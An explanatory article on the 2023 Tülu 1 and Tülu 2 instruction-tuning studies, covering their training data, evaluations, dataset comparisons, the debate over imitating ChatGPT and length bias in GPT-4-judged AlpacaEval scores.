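# Tülu 1 and Tülu 2: two 2023 studies of open instruction tuning and DPO from Hannaneh Hajishirzi's group

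## The two studies and the methods they tested

Tülu is a series of language models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington. The first two versions appeared in June and November 2023, each with a paper on how to turn a newly trained language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers requests. Companies such as OpenAI had learned how to do this but had published few details. The Tülu team wanted to know how well outsiders could do it with data that anyone can download.

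Several groups already claimed they could do it very well. In March 2023, researchers from five universities announced Vicuna, a chatbot built by training LLaMA, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. The training cost about $300. The announcement, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), put the chatbot's quality at more than 90% of ChatGPT's, based on 80 questions written with help from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. GPT-4 also scored each answer out of ten, giving Vicuna a total of 638 points and ChatGPT 693. The developers called the test "fun and non-scientific" and had noticed that GPT-4 was a poor judge of mathematics and code.

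In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) questioned whether a score like that meant that the two systems could do the same things. Most experiments behind such claims, they objected, covered few tasks and relied mainly on other models' judgments. They trained models on twelve public instruction datasets, individually and in mixtures, and gave them all the same tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and safety, as well as the usual comparison judged by GPT-4.

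The team released its training and evaluation code, data and trained models, including separate models for the individual datasets, on 9 June 2023, according to Ai2's *Welcome to Open Instruct*, the project's code page. Tülu, named after a hybrid camel, refers to the LLaMA models that the team trained on its final mixture, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. The team at first asked users to apply for the largest models and approved them by hand, because it saw some risk in releasing big instruction-tuned models without well-tested guides. Wang and colleagues published the paper in the Datasets and Benchmarks Track of NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference. The final version added models based on Meta's newer Llama 2.

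In November, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested newer base models, data and training methods in *Camels in a Changing Climate*. They released a revised data mixture and three sets of models. Tülu 2 is Llama 2 trained on that mixture at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Tülu 2+DPO consists of the same models after a further round of training on preferences. Code Tülu 2 starts from a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained further on computer code. They again made their training and evaluation code public.

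The second paper also has two side experiments. One used QLoRA, which saves memory by compressing the model and training only a small set of added weights. On average, it did 10% worse than full training at the smallest model size and 3% worse at the largest. The other produced Code Tülu 2, which started from a code model. At 7 billion parameters, this raised the score on a programming test from 36.9 to 68.9 but lowered the score for open-ended answers from 73.9 to 58.0.

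### Authorship and Hajishirzi's role

Yizhong Wang and Hamish Ivison are joint first authors of both papers. Hannaneh Hajishirzi is last author of both, which in machine learning usually indicates the project's senior researcher. According to a 2024 GeekWire profile, she had been a professor at the University of Washington since 2014 and a researcher at Ai2 since 2018, and she managed the team behind Tülu jointly with Noah Smith, a co-author of both papers. Hajishirzi also co-authored Self-Instruct and Super-NaturalInstructions, two of the twelve datasets in the first study, so the team was partly evaluating its own earlier work. Neither dataset was included in the final mixture under its own name.

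Hajishirzi's best-known public remarks on the subject date from a year after Tülu 2, when Ai2 released Tülu 3. They concern "post-training", which means everything done to a model after its first, long training run. "The big companies have figured it out," she said in Tech Brew's *AI2’s new release aims to close the gap between open and closed* (2024), but in her view the open-source community had not, because the effort was so large. The Letter Two's *Ai2 Releases Tulu 3 to Unlock the Open-Source Post-Training Black Box* (2024) quotes her as saying of the companies' methods, data and evaluations that "none of this is open to the public". In March 2026 GeekWire reported that she was expected to join the Microsoft organization that runs the company's superintelligence team while keeping her university post, and by May it counted her among the former Ai2 researchers who had made the move.

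### Base models and instruction tuning

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text, usually from a large collection of web pages and books. It may contain a lot of knowledge but still be of little use in conversation. Hajishirzi told Tech Brew that such a model cannot do complex tasks such as mathematical reasoning, does not follow instructions precisely and is not safe. Wang and colleagues left the untuned LLaMA models out of their open-ended test because these could barely follow an instruction without elaborate prompting.

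Instruction tuning continues the training on example requests paired with good responses. The arithmetic hardly changes. The model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), gives a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights so that the token that really comes next becomes more probable. What changes is the text, and which parts of it count. Wang and colleagues put every dataset into one chat format, with one marker to open each user turn, another to open each assistant turn and a third to end each reply. Their loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

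$$L = -\sum_{j} m_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

Here $t_j$ is the token in position $j$, $t_{<j}$ is all the tokens before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with its current weights $\theta$, gives to $t_j$. The factor $m_j$ is 1 if the token belongs to an assistant's reply and 0 otherwise. A reply token adds about 0.7 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01.

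Take a chat with two turns. The user asks for the capital of Australia, and the assistant replies "Canberra". The user then asks whether it is older than Sydney, and the assistant replies "No". If each reply is a single token followed by an end marker, only four tokens count:

$$L = -\log p(\text{Canberra} \mid x_1) - \log p(\text{end} \mid x_1, \text{Canberra}) - \log p(\text{No} \mid x_1, y_1, x_2) - \log p(\text{end} \mid x_1, y_1, x_2, \text{No})$$

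where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two questions with their markers and $y_1$ is the whole first reply. The questions add nothing to the sum, so the model gets no practice in writing them, but it still reads them: they stand to the right of the bar in every term. "Canberra" appears in both roles, first as a target and then as context for the second answer. The end markers count because the model has to learn when to stop. During training the model always sees the dataset's first reply, even where it would have written something else, a practice called teacher forcing. The developers of Vicuna had restricted the loss to the chatbot's side in the same way.

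In both Tülu studies, the team trained models with two passes over the instruction data. They updated all of a model's weights except in the QLoRA runs.

### Where the examples came from

The cheapest source was labelled datasets that language-processing researchers had already built for narrow tasks. Collections such as FLAN V2 contain these datasets rewritten as instructions. For instance, a film review labelled "positive" can become a request to say whether the reviewer liked the film, with a one-word reply. Such data cover many tasks, but the replies are short, averaging 31 tokens in the 100,000 examples that Wang and colleagues sampled from FLAN V2. The FLAN collection also includes chain-of-thought data, which are problems with the reasoning written out before the answer. The team treated these as a separate dataset, CoT.

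Other datasets came from people who wrote requests and answers from scratch. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly, which has 15,011 examples. Open Assistant is a crowdsourced collection of conversations in many languages. The version in the first study has 34,795 examples, with replies averaging 213 tokens.

Writing training examples by hand is slow, so many developers had a stronger model write them, producing what is called distilled data. For Alpaca, Stanford researchers had OpenAI's Davinci-003 generate 52,002 examples, which cost $500 according to LMSYS. GPT4-Alpaca keeps Alpaca's requests but replaces the answers with GPT-4's, which raises the average reply from 65 tokens to 162. Because the requests are the same, comparing the two datasets comes close to a controlled test of what a better teacher model adds.

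ShareGPT was a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. The replies come from models, so this is also distilled data, but the requests come from real users who wanted help with code, résumés or fan fiction. The conversations are long, with about three rounds each and replies that average 358 tokens. LMSYS never released the set it used for Vicuna, so the Tülu team used a reproduction circulating online.

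V1, the final mixture of the first study, combines FLAN V2, CoT, Dolly, Open Assistant, GPT4-Alpaca, ShareGPT and Code-Alpaca, a distilled set of programming tasks. The team concatenated the seven sets, which gave 490,445 examples. V2, the mixture behind Tülu 2, is a third smaller, with 326,154. Ivison and colleagues took fewer examples from FLAN and dropped Dolly, which had done poorly. They added 30,000 examples each from two newer distilled sets, WizardLM and Open-Orca, along with 1,030 carefully chosen examples from LIMA and 7,544 tasks on scientific papers. They also wrote 140 examples so that the model would name itself and its developers correctly, and removed examples that mentioned other systems such as GPT-4 or Claude.

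All of this material gives one reply per request and treats it as correct. Preference data contain two replies to the same request, with the better one marked. Both may be acceptable, and the model learns from the contrast. The first study did not use preference data because open resources for such training were still rare. In the second, the team used a public dataset called UltraFeedback, filtered and reduced to pairs, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on the pairs without first building a separate model to score replies.

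### The tests

The two papers share a set of evaluations, with one addition in the second.

| Test | What it measures | How it is scored | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge: multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Share correct | No |
| GSM8K | School mathematics in word problems | Last number in the reply must be right | No |
| BBH | Reasoning: 23 hard tasks from a larger collection, BIG-Bench | Share correct | No |
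| TydiQA | Reading in 11 languages, with the relevant passage supplied | Overlap with the reference answer | No |
| Codex-Eval | Programming: 164 Python functions to complete | Chance that at least one of ten attempts works | No |
| AlpacaEval | Open-ended requests, 805 in all | Share of replies preferred to Davinci-003's | GPT-4 |
| MT-Bench (second paper only) | Open-ended requests: 80 questions, each with a follow-up | Grade out of ten | GPT-4 |
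| ToxiGen | Hateful text about particular groups, under prompts that invite it | Share of toxic replies; lower is better | A trained classifier |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods, on 818 questions | Share of replies both true and informative | Two trained classifiers |

The first five are scored against fixed answers or by whether a program runs correctly, so a fluent style alone doesn't raise the score. To save time, Wang and colleagues used only 200 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, so each question counts for half a point and a gap of two or three points between models could easily be chance. In the second study, some TruthfulQA prompts also appear in UltraFeedback, so the team left TruthfulQA out of comparisons involving models trained on UltraFeedback.

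For the first study, eighteen researchers and students from Ai2 and the University of Washington also compared replies to 332 requests and judged whether each reply was acceptable on its own.

AlpacaEval scores need the most care because they depend on the judge as well as the model. The team changed its AlpacaEval setup between the two papers, including the version of GPT-4 used as the judge, so the papers' win rates cannot be compared directly. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on V1 has a win rate of 57.3% in the first paper and 64.5% in the second, while its results on the five fixed-answer tests agree to within a tenth of a point.

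## Which open datasets taught which skills

To find out what each dataset contributed, Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each of the twelve, and two more on mixtures. One mixture combined four human-written sets: FLAN V2, CoT, Dolly and Open Assistant. The other, V1, added three sets of replies from OpenAI models to those four. They ran the same tests on all fourteen models.

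| Training data | Examples | MMLU | GSM8K | TydiQA | Codex-Eval | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned LLaMA) | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – | – |
| CoT | 100,000 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 | 33.9 |
| FLAN V2 | 100,000 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 29.8 |
| Dolly | 15,011 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 46.5 | 31.0 | 13.7 | 30.5 |
| Open Assistant | 34,795 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 36.9 |
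| Self-Instruct | 82,439 | 30.4 | 11.0 | 41.3 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 21.8 |
| Alpaca | 52,002 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 21.9 | 29.0 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 52,002 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 | 37.6 |
| Code-Alpaca | 20,022 | 42.5 | 13.5 | 38.9 | 34.2 | 15.8 | 30.1 |
| ShareGPT | 168,864 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 | 42.0 |
| Human mixture | about 250,000 | 50.2 | 38.5 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
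| V1 | 490,445 | 49.3 | 40.5 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 | 45.2 |

The table omits three of the weaker datasets and the BBH scores, which count towards the average.

No dataset was best at everything. Training on CoT raised the GSM8K score from 14.5 to 40.0, and FLAN V2 gave the highest MMLU score, 50.6. But on AlpacaEval, the GPT-4 judge preferred the FLAN V2 model's replies to Davinci-003's only 3.2% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the model trained on ShareGPT, which has long chat replies.

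V1 had the best average, although it came first on only two of the six tests, GSM8K and BBH. Its lead over ShareGPT depends on which tests are included. V1 was ahead by 13.5 points on GSM8K and 15.1 on TydiQA, but behind by 14.0 on AlpacaEval. Without TydiQA, its average lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. At 65 billion parameters, V1 led ShareGPT by only 0.4 points on the six-test average.

### Why some datasets lowered scores

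Training on six of the twelve datasets made LLaMA worse at GSM8K, and training on eight made it worse at TydiQA. Wang and colleagues suspected forgetting. Many of the datasets contain little or no step-by-step reasoning and little non-English text, so two training passes over them could weaken abilities LLaMA already had. Self-Instruct lowered most scores, which they attributed to the poor answers that the original GPT-3 wrote for it.

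The team's fuller results suggest that the style of the replies in the training data was part of the problem. The team ran BBH in two ways, asking for either an immediate answer or reasoning first. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on Super-NaturalInstructions, where replies are very short, scored 37.4 when it answered immediately and 3.3 when it had to reason first. The untuned model scored about 33 both ways. The tuned model could evidently still do many of the tasks, but not when it had to write out its reasoning first. At 13 billion parameters, the same dataset gave poor results both ways. Training on ShareGPT's long replies instead lowered the score for immediate answers. The 13-billion-parameter ShareGPT model scored 23.1 without reasoning and 40.4 with it, against 37.1 and 39.3 for untuned LLaMA.

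### How far the comparison can be trusted

The datasets range from about 15,000 examples to 210,000. They differ even more in training signal, because only reply tokens count in the loss. ShareGPT has roughly 190 million reply tokens and FLAN V2 has 3 million, estimated from dataset averages. Size doesn't explain the whole ranking. Baize, a set of conversations ChatGPT held with itself, was the largest but had an average score of only 29.4, while Open Assistant, a sixth of its size, averaged 36.9.

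A more specific explanation for the CoT result is that the CoT data include GSM8K's training questions, as Ivison and colleagues noted in the second paper. The test questions are different, but the model had been trained on worked solutions to the same kind of problem. On BBH, which has a wider range of reasoning tasks, CoT raised the score by only 2.6 points. Most of the GSM8K gain also disappeared when the model answered without showing its working, scoring 12.5 against 7.0 for untuned LLaMA.

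Chance matters too, because the team used only 200 GSM8K questions. At a score of 40, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

or about 3.5 points. The 25.5-point gain from CoT is far beyond that. Alpaca's five-point loss could be noise, and the difference between CoT's 40.0 and V1's 40.5 is a single question.

Wang and colleagues also credited Code-Alpaca with improving programming, but the evidence depends on how many attempts a model gets at each problem. With ten attempts, as in the table, GPT4-Alpaca did better despite being a general dataset. With one attempt, Code-Alpaca had the best score of the twelve, 21.3, while GPT4-Alpaca scored 15.1, slightly below untuned LLaMA.

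Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca differ only in their answers, so they give the fairest comparison in the table. Replacing Davinci-003's answers with GPT-4's raised the average score by 8.6 points. About four fifths of that gain came from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was also the judge. Scores on GSM8K and Codex-Eval rose by about seven points each, and the score on TydiQA fell by almost eight.

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape...*, later controlled for dataset size by drawing 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets and using them to tune a dozen base models. The broad pattern held. Mathematics data improved mathematics scores, code data improved programming scores, and FLAN made most scores worse. But the effects varied considerably between base models, and two datasets that complemented each other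 in one model could conflict in another. The best predictor of improvement was perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the base model. Data with lower perplexity helped more, and this mattered more than whether the data resembled the test.

### The effect of the base model

Wang and colleagues also kept V1 fixed and changed the model underneath. They used four base models of about 7 billion parameters:

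| Base model | Tokens in its first training | MMLU before tuning | MMLU after V1 | Average after V1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 180 billion | 25.0 | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Pythia | 300 billion | 25.8 | 34.8 | 26.2 |
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 31.5 | 44.8 | 38.3 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 41.8 | 49.2 | 45.7 |

Four models tuned on the same instruction data had averages more than 23 points apart, about as wide a range as the twelve datasets and two mixtures produced on one model. Wang and colleagues thought the difference probably came from how much text each model was pretrained on. The comparison can't establish that, because the models also differ in other ways, but they already ranked in the same order before tuning. At that stage, OPT and Pythia did little better than random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions. After tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 finished slightly ahead of the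 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which averaged 45.2.

Tuning added less to models that were already strong. V1 raised LLaMA's MMLU score by 13.3 points at 7 billion parameters but by only 0.5 at 65 billion, and it lowered the larger model's BBH score from 58.1 to 54.4.

The choice of base model still matters with newer models. For *OpenDataArena* (2025), a team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory repeated the one-dataset-at-a-time experiment with more than 120 datasets and 22 benchmarks. After tuning, Alibaba's Qwen3 had the highest median score in every subject, followed by the older Qwen2.5, and Meta's Llama 3.1 was generally last.

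Starting from a base model specialised for code made Code Tülu 2 better at coding but worse on some other tests. At 7 billion parameters, it scored 68.9 on Codex-Eval, the same as the ordinary Tülu 2 at 70 billion. Most of that score came from Meta's extra training on code, since Code Llama had reached 58.7 before Ivison and colleagues tuned it. The 7-billion-parameter Code Tülu 2 did worse on AlpacaEval than the ordinary Tülu 2 of its size and scored 6.7 points lower on MMLU. The 13-billion-parameter version had similar losses.

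The AlpacaEval loss may be avoidable even when starting from a code model. Meta's tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama scored 71.9, compared with 58.0 for Code Tülu 2. Meta used private data, which Ivison and colleagues suspected was aimed more at open-ended requests.

### From V1 to V2

To make V2 smaller than V1, the team halved FLAN and CoT to 50,000 examples each and reduced GPT4-Alpaca to 20,000. It kept only the highest-rated path through each Open Assistant conversation, which left 7,708 examples. It also added examples from WizardLM, which contains requests of increasing complexity, and Open-Orca, which adds GPT-4's explanations to FLAN questions. With these additions, the share of examples with model-written replies rose from about half to about two thirds.

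The team also raised the maximum length of a training example from 2,048 tokens to 8,192. The old limit would have cut short 63,900 of V2's examples, and the new one cut short only 20. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter V1 models have the same fixed-answer scores as in the first study, apart from a rounding difference, so they were probably the same models, trained with the shorter limit. If so, the comparison between V1 and V2 measures the combined effect of the new data and the longer limit.

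On Llama 2, V2 did better than V1 on programming and open-ended requests at every size, but worse on GSM8K and TydiQA. Ivison and colleagues attributed the GSM8K losses to V2's smaller amount of CoT data. They reported that the average score improved by 13% at 7 billion parameters but only 1% at 70 billion, and suggested that the quality of instruction data may matter less as models grow.

That conclusion depends heavily on ToxiGen, which the first study had left out of its averages. At 7 billion parameters, the share of toxic replies fell from 39.9% with V1 to 7.0% with V2. An improvement of 32.9 points on one of eight tests adds 4.1 points to the average, about two thirds of the whole gain of 6.3. At 70 billion parameters the V1 model already produced no toxic replies, so V2 had nothing to improve. Recalculating the averages without ToxiGen gives a much flatter trend:

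| Size of Llama 2 | V1 average | V2 average | Gain | Gain without ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 47.8 | 54.2 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 13 billion | 56.0 | 60.8 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 70 billion | 71.5 | 72.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

(The gains come from the individual scores, so they can differ by a tenth from the rounded averages.)

The paper also gives two different TruthfulQA scores for the 7-billion-parameter V2 model, 50.2 in the comparison with V1 and 40.8 in the tables on QLoRA and Code Tülu 2. The V1 model's score is also 40.8, so the lower figure may be a copying error. If 40.8 is right, the V2 average falls to 53.0 and the improvement to 11%. Without ToxiGen, the gain would then be only 1.2 points.

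### QLoRA

QLoRA fell further behind full training on some tasks than on others. At 7 billion parameters, it came close on MMLU, scoring 48.8 against 50.4, but scored only 56.1 against 73.9 on AlpacaEval and 20.5 against 34.0 on GSM8K. At 70 billion, it matched full training on MMLU and beat it on BBH and TydiQA, but remained eight points behind on AlpacaEval. The original QLoRA work relied mainly on MMLU, which may be why its developers saw little difference. The comparison wasn't exact, since the QLoRA runs made five passes over the data instead of two and used half the maximum sequence length.

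### Later work on choosing and mixing data

The Tülu team built V1 and V2 by hand, using test results and judgment. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on Tülu, tested whether an automatic method could do better. They restored the full versions of the datasets behind Tülu 2, which gave them 5.8 million examples, and compared nine ways of selecting from them.

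The most successful, RDS+, starts from a small set of sample questions and answers like those the finished model should handle. The model reads each sample $v$ and each candidate training example $d$. Its last layer produces a list of numbers for every token, and a weighted average over the tokens gives one list, $h$, for the whole text. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

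$$s(v,d) = \frac{h(v) \cdot h(d)}{\lVert h(v) \rVert \, \lVert h(d) \rVert}$$

The method then cycles through the samples, each time adding the remaining candidate most similar to that sample, until the training set is full. To build one training set for several tests, the researchers cycled through the tests in the same way.

They selected 326,000 examples, as many as V2 contains, and trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on them. RDS+ averaged 50.9 over seven tests, V2 49.5, and a random selection balanced across the source datasets 47.5. Most of the other methods did worse than the balanced random selection. But RDS+'s advantage over V2 came from GSM8K, where RDS+ scored 35.2 and V2 22.7. Without that test, V2 was slightly ahead, and on AlpacaEval V2 led by almost nine points.

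RDS+ selected data using samples that resembled the tests, which may have given it an unfair advantage. The researchers therefore repeated the selection with questions from Arena Hard, a separate collection of difficult user requests, and the average was still 50.4. With the newer Tülu 3 data and Llama 3.1, however, RDS+ averaged 76.1 using test-like samples but 67.3 using Arena Hard questions. The official Tülu 3 mixture averaged 73.3, below random selection at about 74.7.

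Other researchers have found the advantage of targeted selection hard to reproduce consistently. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) selected 500 to 10,000 examples from a 200,000-example version of the Tülu 2 pool. Besides RDS+, they tested LESS, which compares the changes that a training example and a target question would each make to the model's weights. LESS was best on three of five tests and RDS+ on GSM8K, but random subsets often did as well as the chosen ones, especially as the subsets grew. With Dolci Instruct, a newer Ai2 mixture, RDS+ matched or beat LESS.

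Whether a small selection can replace a whole dataset seems to depend on the dataset. In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026), 10,000 selected examples beat the full data most clearly when they came from a noisy CoT collection. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), 10% of the data beat the full set on nearly every test, though different selection methods improved different abilities. *OpenDataArena* found that very small sets such as LIMA improved models a lot per example but often did worse than larger good ones.

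The same team measured how well a dataset's rank on Qwen2.5 predicted its rank on Qwen3, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The correlation was 0.90 for mathematics datasets and −0.32 for general instruction datasets. The Tülu team's ranking of general chat datasets on the first LLaMA is therefore a poor guide to which of them would help a current model.

Wang and colleagues had simply joined their datasets together and left the question of proportions to others. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, calculated the proportions from small training runs. Their formula predicts the loss on held-out text for each skill $i$:

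$$L_i \approx C_i\left(N_i + k_i\,(N - N_i)^{\alpha_i}\right)^{-\beta_i} + E_i$$

$N$ is the total number of training tokens and $N_i$ the number for that skill. The term with $k_i$ and $\alpha_i$ estimates how many tokens of that skill's data would help as much as the rest of the data does. $\beta_i$ sets how quickly more data reduces the loss, $C_i$ is a scale factor, and $E_i$ is the lower limit of the loss. The researchers varied the amount of data for one skill at a time, fitted the five constants, and then solved for the proportions with the lowest total loss. The loss per skill averaged only 0.66% above the best they found by trying many mixtures. The best proportions changed with the total amount of data, so a mixture tuned on a small run may be wrong for a large one.

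Ai2 still relies on experiments. For *Olmo 3* (2025), it tested changes to a base mixture of 100,000 examples. It also replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1, much as GPT4-Alpaca had replaced those from Davinci-003.

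## How far imitating ChatGPT could go

Seven of the twelve datasets in the first Tülu study contain replies written by other models, mostly OpenAI's. Researchers disagreed at the time about what a model learns from such replies. A few weeks before the study appeared, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, had argued that it mostly learns the other model's style.

### The Berkeley experiments

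In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-2 and the two smallest LLaMA models on ChatGPT's answers. For broad imitation, they combined about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT with 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from Discord chat servers. For targeted imitation, they chose Natural Questions, a test that asks for short facts of the kind found in Wikipedia, and had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers modeled on ten from the test.

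About 70 crowdworkers compared the broad imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, broad imitation lowered the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score from 20 to 15, while targeted imitation raised it to 27, close to ChatGPT's 31. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 17 before imitation training, 10 after broad imitation and 22 after targeted imitation. More broad data didn't help on MMLU or programming either, but using a larger base model did.

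Gudibande and colleagues thought style explained the crowdworkers' ratings. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, untuned LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitator 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. The researchers argued that most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, which uses roughly a thousand times as much text as imitation training. Copying a more knowledgeable model could also do harm, because training a model to state facts it hasn't learned may teach it to guess.

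Answer style may also have affected the Natural Questions scores. The group counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly. Training on chat transcripts leads a model to write long answers, whereas for the targeted data the group had asked ChatGPT to keep answers to a few words. Three worked examples in each prompt should have limited this problem by showing the models what form to use, but some of the drop to 15 and the rise to 27 may still reflect the form of the answers rather than the model's knowledge.

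### Comparing the two studies

In the final version of their paper, Wang and colleagues replied that imitation can bring large gains if the data are diverse enough. V1 can't settle this because it also contains human-written replies. ShareGPT is a better test, since both groups trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on a version of it.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, training on ShareGPT added seven points on MMLU, whereas the Berkeley group had found no improvement. Much of the difference seems to come from how each group gave the test. Wang and colleagues got the seven-point gain when they asked questions without examples. The Berkeley group put five solved questions before each new one, and when Wang and colleagues did the same, ShareGPT added only 1.3 points. The solved questions had probably already shown the untuned model how to answer, so tuning had less to add. Programming scores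 also depended on the test method. ShareGPT helped when the model had ten attempts at each problem, but with one attempt the score stayed at about 16.

ShareGPT appeared to help with mathematics, which the Berkeley group didn't test, but the evidence is weak. In the final Tülu paper, training on ShareGPT nearly doubled the 13-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score, to 27.0. But the June version reported a score of only 16.0, and the 7-billion-parameter model didn't improve at all.

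The two groups agreed on more than the title *The False Promise* suggests. Both found that targeted data worked. CoT data improved results on GSM8K, much as the synthetic questions did on Natural Questions. Both also concluded that better base models would help most.

### The distance from ChatGPT

The final Tülu paper's headline result is that the best model in any given evaluation reached, on average, 87% of ChatGPT's performance. This figure uses the highest score on each test, from models of different sizes trained on different data, so no single model did that well. The 65-billion-parameter Tülu averaged 56.7 against ChatGPT's 72.3, which is 78% of ChatGPT's average and 65% of GPT-4's.

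| Test | Untuned LLaMA, 65 billion | Tülu, 65 billion | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 58.7 | 59.2 | 67.9 | 82.4 |
| GSM8K | 50.0 | 59.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 |
| BBH | 58.1 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 88.0 |
| TydiQA | 56.8 | 56.6 | 51.9 | 70.8 |
| Codex-Eval | 46.9 | 49.4 | 88.4 | 94.1 |
| AlpacaEval | – | 61.8 | 83.6 | 93.5 |
| Average | – | 56.7 | 72.3 | 86.9 |

Wang and colleagues wrote that Tülu trailed ChatGPT in every setting, but in their results it scored higher than ChatGPT on TydiQA. That test also raises the 87% average, because the best open model there reached 113% of ChatGPT's score, partly offsetting programming, where the best reached 64%. They warned that OpenAI might have trained its models on some of the test material, which would exaggerate the gap.

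The gains also shrank beyond MMLU. The next table shows average scores on the five fixed-answer tests, on which ChatGPT averaged 70.1.

| Size of LLaMA | Untuned | After V1 | Gain | Gain without GSM8K | Share of the gap to ChatGPT closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 26.7 | 36.2 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 22% |
| 13 billion | 33.6 | 42.9 | 9.3 | 5.2 | 26% |
| 30 billion | 47.6 | 52.5 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 22% |
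| 65 billion | 54.1 | 55.7 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 10% |

The untuned 30-billion-parameter model did better than the tuned 13-billion one, and the untuned 65-billion model did better than the tuned 30-billion one. Above the smallest size, moving to the next larger base model therefore helped more than tuning on V1. The smaller models also had more room to improve. As a share of each model's gap to ChatGPT, the gain from tuning fell clearly only at 65 billion parameters. At that size, the whole gain came from GSM8K, and V1 included GSM8K's training questions.

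Training settings may have made the decline steeper. The team cut examples off at 1,024 tokens for the two larger models and at 2,048 for the smaller ones. The average ShareGPT example is about 1,370 tokens long, so the larger models missed part of many conversations.

By December 2023, Ivison and colleagues were presenting Tülu 2, with its newer base models and data, as "an open-source ChatGPT equivalent".

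### What the GPT-4 judge rewarded

On the six-test average, the 13-billion-parameter ShareGPT model beat the model trained on the human-written mixture, 42.0 to 39.2. Without AlpacaEval, the order reverses:

$$\text{ShareGPT: } \frac{49.3 + 27.0 + 40.4 + 30.5 + 34.1}{5} = 36.3$$

$$\text{Human mixture: } \frac{50.2 + 38.5 + 39.6 + 47.0 + 25.0}{5} = 40.1$$

Of the seven distilled datasets, only ShareGPT raised this five-test average above the untuned model's 33.6. GPT4-Alpaca, the second-best dataset on AlpacaEval, lowered it to 32.5, mainly because the TydiQA score fell by almost 20 points.

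To study GPT-4's preferences as a judge, Wang and colleagues counted the distinct tokens in each reply. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, a model's average count had a correlation of 0.96 with its win rate. They then built a dummy judge that always chose the reply with the higher count. It generally gave higher win rates than GPT-4 did, but a linear fit to its win rates explained 91% of the variation in GPT-4's.

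This doesn't prove that GPT-4 was judging replies by their length alone, and Wang and colleagues did not think it was. The figures compare averages for whole models, so they don't show how often the dummy and GPT-4 agreed on individual pairs of replies. Length and quality may also rise together. A model trained on FLAN's very short answers may respond poorly to a request for advice because it leaves out most of what the user needs. To separate the effects of length and quality, researchers would have to change the length of a model's replies without changing the model.

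Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested the effect of length by asking the same models to be either concise or detailed. By then AlpacaEval compared replies with GPT-4 Turbo's. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard replies was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. The concise prompt still asked for all the necessary information, so length had a large effect of its own.

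They corrected for it by fitting a formula to the judge's choices:

$$q = \operatorname{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\sigma}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $q$ is the predicted chance that the judge prefers model $m$ to the baseline $b$ on request $x$. The $\theta$ terms represent the models' general quality, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of their replies, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The fitted number $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the choice, and the tanh function limits the effect of very large differences. The last term accounts for requests that suit one model better than the other. The corrected win rate is the average of $q$ over the 805 requests with the two lengths set equal, which removes the length term.

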